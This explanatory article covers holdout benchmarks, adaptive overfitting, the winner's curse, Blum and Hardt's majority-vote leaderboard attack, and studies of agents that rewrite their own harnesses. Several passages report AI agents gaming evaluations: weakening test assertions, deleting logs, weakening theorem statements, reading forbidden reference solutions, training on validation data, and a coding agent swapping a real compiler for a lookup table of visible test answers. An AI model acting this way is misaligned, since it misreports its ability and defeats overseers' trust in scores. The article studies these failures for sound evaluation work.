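# Holdout benchmarks and the separation of evaluation data from training data

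## Training data, test data and the loop that connects them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems such as image classifiers, language models, or agents that carry out long jobs on a computer. In a holdout benchmark, developers build the system without using the tasks, so the score estimates how well it will do on tasks that are new to it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to a few instructions: split the data, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let their builders compete. The estimate becomes less reliable when the training and test data stop being separate. This can happen directly, when someone trains a system on the test questions, or through the routine cycle of testing a system, changing it, and testing it again.

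Test data is kept separate from training data because programs can memorise the examples they learn from. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customer emails into orders and complaints, and its staff have already sorted 1,000 by hand. A program that stores all 1,000 emails with their labels will get every one of them right but will be useless on new emails. Most systems memorise less completely than this, but they do pick up accidents of their training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe any sample as a mixture of real properties of the process that produced it and idiosyncrasies that disappear when someone draws a new sample. Fitting either can raise a program's score on the training emails. If the company sets aside 200 emails until the program is finished, fitting the idiosyncrasies of the other 800 won't improve its score on those 200.

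### What a benchmark score estimates

Let A be a system, x a task and s(A, x) the score of A on that task, between 0 and 1 (often simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure). The tasks come from some source D, for instance all the bug reports that users file against a certain kind of software. The true performance of A is its expected score on a fresh task:

V(A) = E[s(A, x)], with x drawn at random from D

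The E stands for expectation, the average over everything the source could supply, weighted by how often it turns up. Nobody can compute V(A) directly, since nobody has all the tasks. Evaluators compute the average over n sampled tasks instead:

B(A) = (1/n) × [s(A, x₁) + s(A, x₂) + … + s(A, xₙ)]

The benchmark score, V(A), is an average over tasks. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so an evaluator may run each task several times. V(A) is then an average over runs as well as tasks.

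The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. Its *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of the publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one figure without making clear which they mean. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it must account for the chance that a different sample of questions would have given a different result.

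B(A) is an unbiased estimate of V(A) provided that the n tasks are drawn at random from D and A is chosen without reference to them. If A is fixed before the tasks are drawn, each s(A, xᵢ) has expected value V(A), and so does their average. This reasoning fails if the tasks come first and the choice of A depends on them. The tasks then helped determine which A the builders ended up with, and on average they will suit that A better than fresh tasks would. Dwork and colleagues state the same condition in statistical terms. They write that a holdout estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout data, and that the guarantees attached to p-values and confidence intervals apply only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data.

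An unbiased score still has random error. If a system's true pass rate is 60%, its score on 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a single test can easily give 56% or 65%. This error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Choosing a system based on its test results adds an error that tends to raise the score, because people choose systems that score well.

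A second limit concerns D. A score on bug reports from Python projects estimates performance on more bug reports of the same kind. It does not measure whether the system can also draft contracts, even if the holdout is perfectly clean.

### Development set, selection set and final holdout

In practice, people build a system in an improvement loop: they propose a change, score it, keep or reject it, and start again. Scoring every change uses up tasks beyond those in the training data. A two-way split would be enough if people built the system in one pass, but with a loop it helps to name the evaluation data by how the loop uses it.

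Builders may study the development set freely, reading its tasks and working out what went wrong in each failure. They use scores on the selection set, which many textbooks call the validation set, to decide which changes to keep, and they can do this without reading any of its tasks. The final holdout is used only after the loop has stopped, when someone runs the finished system on it. Nothing from that run goes back into the design. Of the three sets, only the final holdout meets the condition for an unbiased estimate.

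A selection set and a final holdout differ only in how they are used, so the difference is easy to lose. A simple example is an agent that improves its own software. It consists of a language model and a harness, the code that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Agents that rewrite this code already exist. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists Gödel Agent, DGM and SICA, among others, as systems that modify their own logic or code base.

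Suppose a team has 200 bug-fixing tasks. It gives an agent 100 of them for development and puts the other 100 in a test folder that the agent cannot open. Each night the agent studies its failures on the development tasks and rewrites its harness. A script also runs every new version on the test tasks so the team can chart real progress. Version 1 passes 60 test tasks and version 2 passes 63. Version 3 does better than version 2 on the development tasks but passes only 58 test tasks, so the script restores version 2, which looks like a sensible precaution against overfitting. After forty versions, the best one passes 71 test tasks, and the team publishes 71% as its result on held-out tasks.

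The rule for restoring old versions kept a version only if it scored well on the test tasks, so the final harness is the one that happened to do best on those 100 tasks. The test folder therefore stopped being a holdout on the night of version 3, even though no file in it had changed, nobody had trained on the tasks, and the agent had never seen one. The harness's true performance may be 71%, or it may be 66%. The team can't tell which from the published figure and has no untouched tasks left to test it on.

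Teams of people do the same thing. Dwork and colleagues observe that researchers rarely use a holdout only once, because they consult it to tune settings, choose variables and decide when to stop training. Competition entrants can just as easily adjust their models in response to holdout scores, because they see their position on a public leaderboard. Google explained in a blog post that when a team modifies its model because of an earlier holdout score, the model becomes dependent on the holdout data, and that the classic method assumes the two are independent.

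For self-improving agents the dependency is part of the algorithm. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write out the loop that most methods of this kind share. At round t the current harness Hₜ runs on a set of tasks, a language model reads a summary of the results and proposes several new harnesses, and each of these runs on the same tasks. Then

Hₜ₊₁ = whichever of Hₜ and the new candidates has the highest measured score

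Xia and colleagues call the reuse of tasks adaptive because the candidates in each round depend on measurements from the same tasks in earlier rounds. Ordinary evaluation of a finished system has no such feedback.

Designers of these systems know about the problem and mostly keep some tasks apart, but the names they give the splits can mislead. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its tasks into a held-in and a held-out split. The agent sees records of its failures on the held-in tasks only. An automatic gate then accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one split and falls on neither. The held-out tasks are hidden from the agent that proposes edits, but their scores help decide which edits stay, which makes them a selection set. Because the gate rejects any edit that lowers the held-out count, some rise in the final held-out score is to be expected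 even if true performance does not change.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates search data from test data in one experiment but not in another. For mathematics, the researchers search with 250 problems and evaluate the chosen harness on 200 others. For TerminalBench-2, they run both the search and the final evaluation on the same 89 command-line tasks. They disclose this and explain that repeated tuning on this benchmark is standard practice, and that it is so small and expensive that a separate split would materially weaken the search signal. They also inspected the resulting code, by hand and by automatic pattern matching, for text specific to particular tasks. That check can find an answer copied into a prompt, but not a harness that won because several of its changes happened to suit those 89 tasks, since such a harness contains no suspicious text.

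*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a cleaner design for agents that do machine learning research, with disjoint training, validation and holdout splits. The table lists these names side by side.

| Source | Name of the data | What reaches the loop | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | evolve set | run records and scores | development and selection |
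| Lee and colleagues | search set | run records and scores | development and selection |
| Zhang and colleagues | held-in split | run records and scores | development and selection |
| Zhang and colleagues | held-out split | pass counts, at the gate | selection |
| Bertran and colleagues | validation set | a score, or a single bit, per model | selection |
| Bertran and colleagues | holdout | nothing | final holdout |

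### Four routes from the test to the system

An evaluation can influence the system it tests in four ways, one of which is through its scores. Each distorts a different part of the estimate.

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public, so the training data may contain test questions word for word or in paraphrase. This is called contamination, and it breaks the condition directly because A now depends on x₁ to xₙ. Contamination can also happen without any change to a model's weights, as when an agent writes the answer to a known task into its own prompt. Xia and colleagues guard against this with a second language model that checks every proposed edit and rejects those containing names, values or answers from the evolve set.

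When scores guide the search, as in the example of the forty versions, A depends on the tasks through those scores, even if no task text is transferred. Each score carries little information, but a loop can use a great many of them. How fast the damage accumulates is a statistical question.

A system may also read the answers during the test. This can happen even if its builders chose A with no knowledge of the tasks, when the tasks come with their solutions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe this on coding benchmarks made from real software projects, where the agent searches the project's version history and finds the repair that a human programmer made. Fresh tasks don't help if their histories also contain the repairs, because the agent would score well on them and still fail on a live bug that nobody has fixed. Reference material that the agent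 may consult poses the same danger. Lee and colleagues let their system look up solved mathematics problems in a collection of at least 500,000, but first removed the overlap between that collection and the evaluation problems.

Last, the system can change the evaluator, meaning the code, answer key, task list and acceptance rule that turn its output into a score. Then s is no longer the function that the evaluation was meant to average. Shah and Kathrotia mention agents that weaken the assertions in a test or delete execution logs. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for self-improving agents, adds an example from software with mathematical proofs attached, where an agent can weaken a theorem's statement or add an assumption so that the proof succeeds without any improvement to the program.

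These differences affect which remedy works. Using questions written after a model finished training addresses contamination. Reporting scores less precisely or less often slows the leak of information about the test through those scores. Neither stops an agent that can edit the grading script from giving itself full marks, even on unseen questions.

### Labelled and structural separation

There are two ways to close any of these routes. For example, if a file of test tasks is in a directory where an agent works, the team can name it "test, do not use". Or it can store the file under another user account and give the agent's process no permission to open it, so that the operating system blocks every attempt to read it.

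The name is a case of labelled separation, which works only if whoever reads the label obeys it. Labels are easy to add, and they help people who want to respect them and programs designed to do so; a developer who wants to keep benchmark data out of a training set needs some way to recognise it. The permission is a case of structural separation, which the arrangement of data, permissions and processes enforces whether or not the system complies. An instruction in an agent's prompt is also a label, however firmly worded. Shah and Kathrotia note that agents in command-line environments read leaked reference solutions even where the prompt explicitly forbids it, and they recommend that developers keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. *L3M* likewise calls for someone other than the optimizer to hold the evaluation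 criteria, with separate access permissions.

A structural restriction blocks only the routes it was built to block. Read-only storage stops an agent from editing the answer key, but the agent can still read the key unless the team also removes read permission. Even a file that the agent can neither read nor edit can still influence it through scores. If the agent can change its own permissions, the restriction again depends on the agent's cooperation, as a label does.

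Bertran and colleagues restrict the agent's access to validation and holdout data in different ways. The validation examples are absent from the agent's workspace, but the agent can submit a model through an entry point and get back a score or, in some runs, one bit indicating whether the model beat the previous best. This feedback guides the search, and the experimenters chose how much information it contains. The experimenters' own code runs the holdout evaluation afterwards, and the agent never receives the result.

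## How repeated scoring turns a test set into training data

A single score reveals little about hidden test tasks. On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, it can take only 101 values, so it contains fewer than seven bits of information. A loop that collects hundreds of scores obtains much more information, and how much this damages the test depends on how the loop uses the scores.

Three errors build up when a team scores many systems on the same tasks. Selection error comes from picking the system with the best score, which on average had good luck as well as ability. Multiple-testing error comes from the number of scores, because a team that takes many measurements will find a few that are far off, even if it doesn't pick a system. Adaptive error comes from using earlier scores to decide what to build next. The first two do limited damage, which a team can calculate in advance, but adaptive error can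 grow far faster.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a team tests 100 versions of an agent on the same 1,000 tasks, and every version has a true pass rate of 70%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points

The team looks only at the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. This puts it at about 73.6%, so the team sees an improvement of 3.6 points where there is none.

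Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In general, the expected inflation among k equally good candidates is κₖ × σ / √n, where n is the number of tasks, σ is the standard deviation of the result on a single task, and κₖ is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κₖ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. It reaches 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only about one point to the inflation in the example, while quadrupling the number of tasks halves it.

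A rule that keeps only changes that appear to be improvements has a similar effect even when there is just one candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that lowers true performance by one standard error of the measurement. Such a change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the loop then records a gain even though performance has fallen. In those cases, the measured effect exceeds the true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

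Real candidates are rarely independent. Two versions of one agent mostly pass and fail the same tasks, and if the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects which one wins and inflates the winner's score. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.75 the 3.6 points become 1.8. The shared error still makes the winner's score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

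Hu and Tang measured the two parts in experiments where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The part specific to each candidate made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a measured gain. For equally good candidates, that would reduce the inflation to between 66% and 77% of what it would be if the errors were independent.

True differences between candidates also reduce inflation, because part of the winner's lead then reflects a higher true pass rate. Suppose the true pass rates of the 100 versions vary with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the measurement error. The winner will appear about 5.1 points better than the average version, and half of that lead will be real.

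Public leaderboards have both features. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much selection inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, using results from 173 systems. The researchers repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked all the systems on it, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger size. The two systems tied for the lead scored 79.2%, and the researchers attribute about 0.9 points of that to selection. If all 173 systems had been equally good, with independent errors, the expected inflation would have been nearly 5 points.

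Even 0.9 points is large compared with the usual gap between a new top score and the previous one. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues found that seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Keeping the tasks private would not have reduced this error, which comes from the random choice of tasks.

### Testing many candidates fixed in advance

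A company decides to adopt any system that scores at least 73% on its 1,000 tasks. A system with a true pass rate of 70% has about a 2% chance of reaching that score by luck. If the company tests 100 such systems and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 87%. Each score is an unbiased measurement, and the risk is higher only because the company tests so many systems.

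The usual remedy is to demand a wider margin of error, one that holds for all the scores at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the standard result for k classifiers that someone has fixed without reference to the n test items. It combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray, with the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

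Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

With n = 10,000 items and k = 400 candidates, ε is about 2.2 points. With at least 95% confidence, all 400 scores are within 2.2 points of their true values, including the score of whichever candidate the team picks, so the bound still holds after selection. The margin is 1.4 points for a single candidate and 3.0 for a million. Because the margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, a moderately large test set can be used to score a very large number of them.

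The list of hypotheses must be complete before anyone sees a score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write that it is easy to account for multiple tests when the tested hypotheses are known and independent of the holdout. They contrast this with choosing hypotheses adaptively, as in a simulation known as Freedman's paradox. In the simulation, the outcome is unrelated to any of the explanatory variables. An analyst keeps the variables that look statistically significant and fits a new equation to those alone, using the same data. The new equation then appears to show significant relationships because the standard test does not account for how the analyst chose the variables.

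### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt show how far adaptive choice can go with an attack on a competition leaderboard by an entrant who never looks at the data. In a competition of this kind, the organiser hides the correct labels, and entrants submit lists of predicted labels and get back a score. Take a test set of n = 10,000 items, half with the label 0 and half with the label 1. A slightly strengthened version of the attack has three steps:

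1. Generate k = 400 lists of random labels and submit each one for a score.
2. If a list scores below 50%, invert it by changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the 400 lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets about half of the items right, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Inverting a list that scored 49.6% produces one that scores 50.4%, so after the second step every list scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. Each list is then right about any particular item with probability 0.504, barely better than chance. When 400 such lists vote on each item, the correct label gets on average about 3.2 more votes than the wrong one. The difference varies by about 20 votes from item to item, but this small average lead is enough to put the correct label ahead on more than 56% of the items.

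As long as k is much smaller than n, the expected score is approximately

1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

which comes to about 56.4% in this example. The entrant's true accuracy is still 50%, since the votes on any new item would be coin flips. None of the gain carries over.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists that score below 50% instead of inverting them. The gain still grows with √(k/n), but the attack wastes half of its submissions and would reach only about 54.5% here. It needs to know only whether each list scored above or below 50%, not the exact score. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The final submission did well on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000.

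The table compares the three kinds of error on a test set of 10,000 balanced binary items, in percentage points above the true accuracy of 50%.

| Lists submitted | Best single list, on average | 95% margin for lists fixed in advance | Majority vote, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 6.4 |

The margin of 2.2 points is correct for the 400 random lists. It doesn't apply to the majority vote, which is a 401st list that the entrant built from the earlier scores. Those scores can fall above or below 50% in 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, and each pattern leads to its own final list. A bound that covers the final list has to cover every list the entrant could have ended up with. Replacing 400 with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula widens the margin to about 12 points. Because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, adaptive error can grow with the square root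 of k, while the error for lists fixed in advance grows only with the square root of log k.

Attacks of this type require very little adaptivity. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out that all the queries except the last are independent of each other. They also note that the final vote resembles boosting, a common technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. An analyst could overfit to the test set this way without intending to.

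A developer might try ten small changes to an agent's harness, one at a time, on 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks. If each change alters the result on about 2% of the tasks and is as likely to turn a failure into a pass as the reverse, none has any true effect. By chance, about five will still seem to help, by roughly 0.36 points each. If the developer adopts all of those and they don't interfere with one another, the score rises by about 1.8 points. Adopting only the best one would add about 0.7 points. Combining chance gains this way is in effect a small-scale majority-vote attack.

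A loop that keeps one current version and replaces it only when a new one scores higher can partly limit score inflation. The current version was selected partly because of luck on these tasks, so a new version without that luck has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. In their experiments, gains accepted against an already selected version were overstated by less than their model predicted for fresh tasks, which is consistent with lock-in but does not prove it. Lock-in may also cause the loop to reject real improvements, and it does not remove the inflation. In their preregistered study, the final version's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

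The attack also weakens when each item has many possible answers. With two labels, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, while with a thousand it rules out only one. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They tested this on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories. Their strongest attack started from a model that was about 75% accurate and chose between likely categories for each image. After 5,000 submissions it had overfitted by about 3%. On a balanced binary test set of the same size, the formula above gives about 10 points.

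### How many adaptive questions a test set can answer

The majority-vote attack exploits a leaderboard that reports scores with little or no change. An organiser could instead add random noise to each score or withhold some scores, as in the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's proposal for leaderboards. To study how much any such method could achieve, theorists describe a game between a holder, who has n random samples from a source, and an analyst, who asks for averages over the source, such as a model's true accuracy. The holder may compute the answers by any method, but each must be within a fixed margin of the true average over the source.

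If the analyst fixes its questions in advance, the holder can report sample averages and accurately answer a number of questions exponential in n. If the analyst is adaptive, sample averages can fail after a number of questions proportional to n. For example, by the reasoning above, a majority vote over k = n random lists would score about 79% at a true accuracy of 50%. If the holder uses a fresh batch of samples for each question, it can still answer only a number of questions proportional to n. Adding calibrated noise raises the limit to roughly n² questions.

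In general, no practical method can do much better than adding noise. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient holder of n samples can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this to about n², which matches what noise can achieve. Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The data must also have enough dimensions that the samples cannot cover most of the possible cases.

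The proofs construct an analyst that works out which samples the holder has. It uses fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films and software. A distributor watermarks each customer's copy differently, so that an illegal copy can be traced to at least one of the customers who made it. The analyst designs its questions in the same way, so that accurate answers reveal one of the samples. Encryption hides the parts of each question that concern items the holder doesn't have. The analyst then leaves the identified sample out of its later questions and repeats the process. Once it has found nearly all the samples, it can ask a question for which they give a badly wrong answer. Hardt and Ullman's analyst uses about n² questions to find each of the n samples, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive version of the code that finds them all with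 about n².

Noise is essential if the analyst has unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an analyst needs only about n log n questions, where n is the number of samples, to defeat any holder that uses no randomness of its own. It also shows that against an analyst with realistic computing power, a holder without randomness can still answer about n² questions accurately by expanding a few random bits from its samples into a long sequence that looks random.

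These worst-case results show that no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to every analyst on every source. They do not predict how much a particular research team will overfit. Staying below n² questions also does not make an ordinary leaderboard safe, because that limit applies to holders that protect their answers, and most leaderboards report the exact score. For 10,000 items, n² is 100 million, yet 400 exact scores were enough to gain 6.4 points.

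The analyst in the proofs also differs from a researcher because it knows the distribution the samples came from and wants to make the holder fail. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) calls this unrealistic because a competitor who already knew the full distribution would not need the holdout or the competition. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) likewise considers the usual model too strong for most applications, and defines a version in which the analyst does not know the distribution. But removing the analyst's advantage may not remove the limit. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* concedes that, from one perspective, a holder with bounded computing power still cannot answer more than about n² questions when both sides start with the same information.

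A more promising explanation for why ordinary research does better is how analysts use what they learn. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models an analyst as a system that updates its memory after each answer. If the influence of old answers fades by a constant factor at every step, an efficient method can answer the analyst's questions with error that grows only with the logarithm of their number, as it does for questions fixed in advance. If the influence hardly fades, the paper's bound returns to the square-root growth of the adaptive case. In some standard optimisation procedures, the influence fades quickly enough for the logarithmic result to apply. It may not in a self-improving agent that archives every earlier version and its score, because the agent can combine results from any point in the search.

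Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard reports every score. Small differences in score then don't affect what the analyst does next. The majority-vote attack depends on those differences, because it gets its information from hundreds of scores barely distinguishable from chance.

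## How much overfitting to reused benchmarks has been measured

Few researchers deliberately exploit a test set as the majority-vote attacker does. To measure how much overfitting ordinary reuse causes, researchers run existing systems on tasks that played no part in choosing them and compare the new scores with the old ones. They have done this for image classifiers, data-science competitions and, in 2026, AI agents that train models or rewrite their own software. Most of the evidence on research by humans suggests little overfitting. The evidence on agents is mixed, and some of the most alarming results measure something other than adaptive overfitting.

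### Image classifiers and competitions

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade improving image classifiers on the same two public test sets, ImageNet and the smaller, ten-class CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by following the original procedure for collecting and labelling images. Existing models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

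Models that scored higher on the old test sets generally scored higher on the new ones too, and their lead tended to be larger there. Years of overfitting could produce drops of this size, but it should also have made the gains from the old sets shrink or vanish on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Bertran and colleagues, who review this work, agree that the pattern points away from adaptive overfitting as the main cause. A drop between two test sets measures overfitting only if the sets are equally difficult, and even a careful reconstruction may not achieve that.

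Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It scores each submission on one part of the hidden data for the public leaderboard and on another part for the final ranking. Entrants can adapt their submissions to their public scores, but they learn their final scores only when the competition ends. If the organiser splits the data at random, both parts are equally hard on average, so harder data can't explain a lower final score. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

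Several explanations fit these results. Feldman and colleagues point to the number of classes, and Zrnic and Hardt point to analysts' fading memory of old scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) add that competing models tend to make the same predictions, and they prove tighter bounds for models that agree. For example, if two models were each 75% accurate on 10,000 images and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 37.5% of the images, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. If exactly one were right on only 4% of the images, the standard error would be at most 0.2 points, and the worse model would be much less likely to score higher by chance.

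In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of automated tuning runs, in which software chose a model's settings by validation score. According to Bertran and colleagues, the reanalysis showed that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes so severe that the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

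A developer can also benefit from luck without any adaptive search, by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Fresh prompts from visitors don't prevent this, because the inflation comes from choosing which score to publish. This selection also distorts the ranking, since a developer who tests only one variant doesn't get an inflated score this way.

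### Research agents that see only scores

A strategy that works for general reasons may take only a line or two to describe, but one that works only because it fits particular test items takes more, because a full description has to include information about those items. Bertran and colleagues used this idea to look for overfitting in AI agents that do machine learning research. An agent suits the experiment better than a human researcher because it can start with no memory of earlier runs, so the experimenters control what information it has.

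They used separate copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, for three jobs:

1. An explorer edits training code, trains models and submits each one for a score on the validation data, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor reads the record of the search and describes the winning strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
3. A reproducer receives the description, the training data and some starter code, and builds the model again. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or the record of the search.

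The experiment covered eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene measurements, film reviews, two sets of images to classify, one set of images to generate, text for language modelling, and pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked. The descriptions were terse. One description for the film reviews included little more than a small pretrained language model, an optimiser and its settings, and the batch size.

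The explorer's validation scores stayed close to its holdout scores on all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues then tested whether a reproducer could match, to within 5%, each of the 41 models that had set a new best validation score. Given a 32-token description, it matched 38. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and doubling the description length did not reduce the number of failures. In a language-modelling run, a strategy with about 30 unusual choices could be compressed to 16 tokens without loss, but performance collapsed at 8.

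The 5% margin makes this test too easy on some datasets. On the census records, a reproducer given an empty description still reached 79.2% accuracy. The best model, in a later run with one-bit feedback, reached 81.9%, so the empty description would have come within 5% of it. The same is true of the film reviews, where the figures are 91.1% and 94.3%. The gene data are a harder test, because the empty description gave only 61.8% against a best result of 74.9%. The short descriptions passed there too.

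In another set of runs, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, this one-bit feedback led to holdout performance at least as good as full scores did, across three runs with each kind of feedback. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by no more than 1.9 points. Apparently, the agents chose between strategies different enough for a yes or no to distinguish, and made little use of the exact scores. Short feedback also allows a mathematical bound on overfitting, because it can lead to only a limited number of final models.

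Still, the validation sets were large for the amount of searching. The smallest classification set had 5,000 images. At 94% accuracy, a score on that many images has a standard error of about 0.34 points, so the best of 300 equally good models would score about 1 point above its true accuracy. An attacker with 300 submissions could gain about 8 points on 5,000 balanced binary items. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents were doing anything like the attack, but the results don't show what would happen if the same agents searched just as hard against 50 tasks.

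Another gap in the evidence is that Claude may have picked up information about the test sets during its own training. For most of the datasets, Bertran and colleagues made their validation and holdout sets by randomly dividing a standard public test set in two. Such information would help on both halves, so the difference between the two scores would not reveal it. The researchers banned ready-made image models on ImageNet for a similar reason, and they concede that datasets collected after Claude's training would test the point more directly.

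### Agents that can read the tests

Bertran and colleagues also tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorer to maximise validation performance by any means and let it open the validation examples with their labels. For some datasets, they made the validation set much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that a model could match only by memorising them. Under these conditions, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout.

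The agents reached those scores mostly by training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, and others switched to them entirely for a second phase of training. This is very direct contamination, so the 38 cases provide little evidence of how far an agent can overfit through scores alone. They do show that the compression test can give a negative result. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match any of the 38 overfitted models to within 5%, because they had no validation examples to train on. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64 models, so a check of this kind would have caught every overfitted model but raised 6 false alarms.

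An agent that can read its software tests has the same opportunity. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and, on average, about 59 tests that it could read and run without limit. About 93 more tests were hidden. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would require both in a single query.

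The agents almost always scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores were on the largest programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in reference program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

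The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the lookup table.

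Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a reward hacking gap. That term is too strong, because the hidden tests are not new samples from the same source as the visible ones, and combining features is harder than handling them separately. Even the real compiler had a gap of 10 points. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as deliberate cheating, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

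When combined tests were added to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. In either case the visible tests are a development set, and the compiler example shows how much harm selecting on one can do.

### Harness evolution on small task sets

Agents that rewrite their own harness usually work with far fewer tasks than an image classifier has test images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired edition of the 89 command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues used for both search and evaluation. They used 45 tasks for the search, another 10 to choose among the harnesses it produced, and the remaining 34 for the final test.

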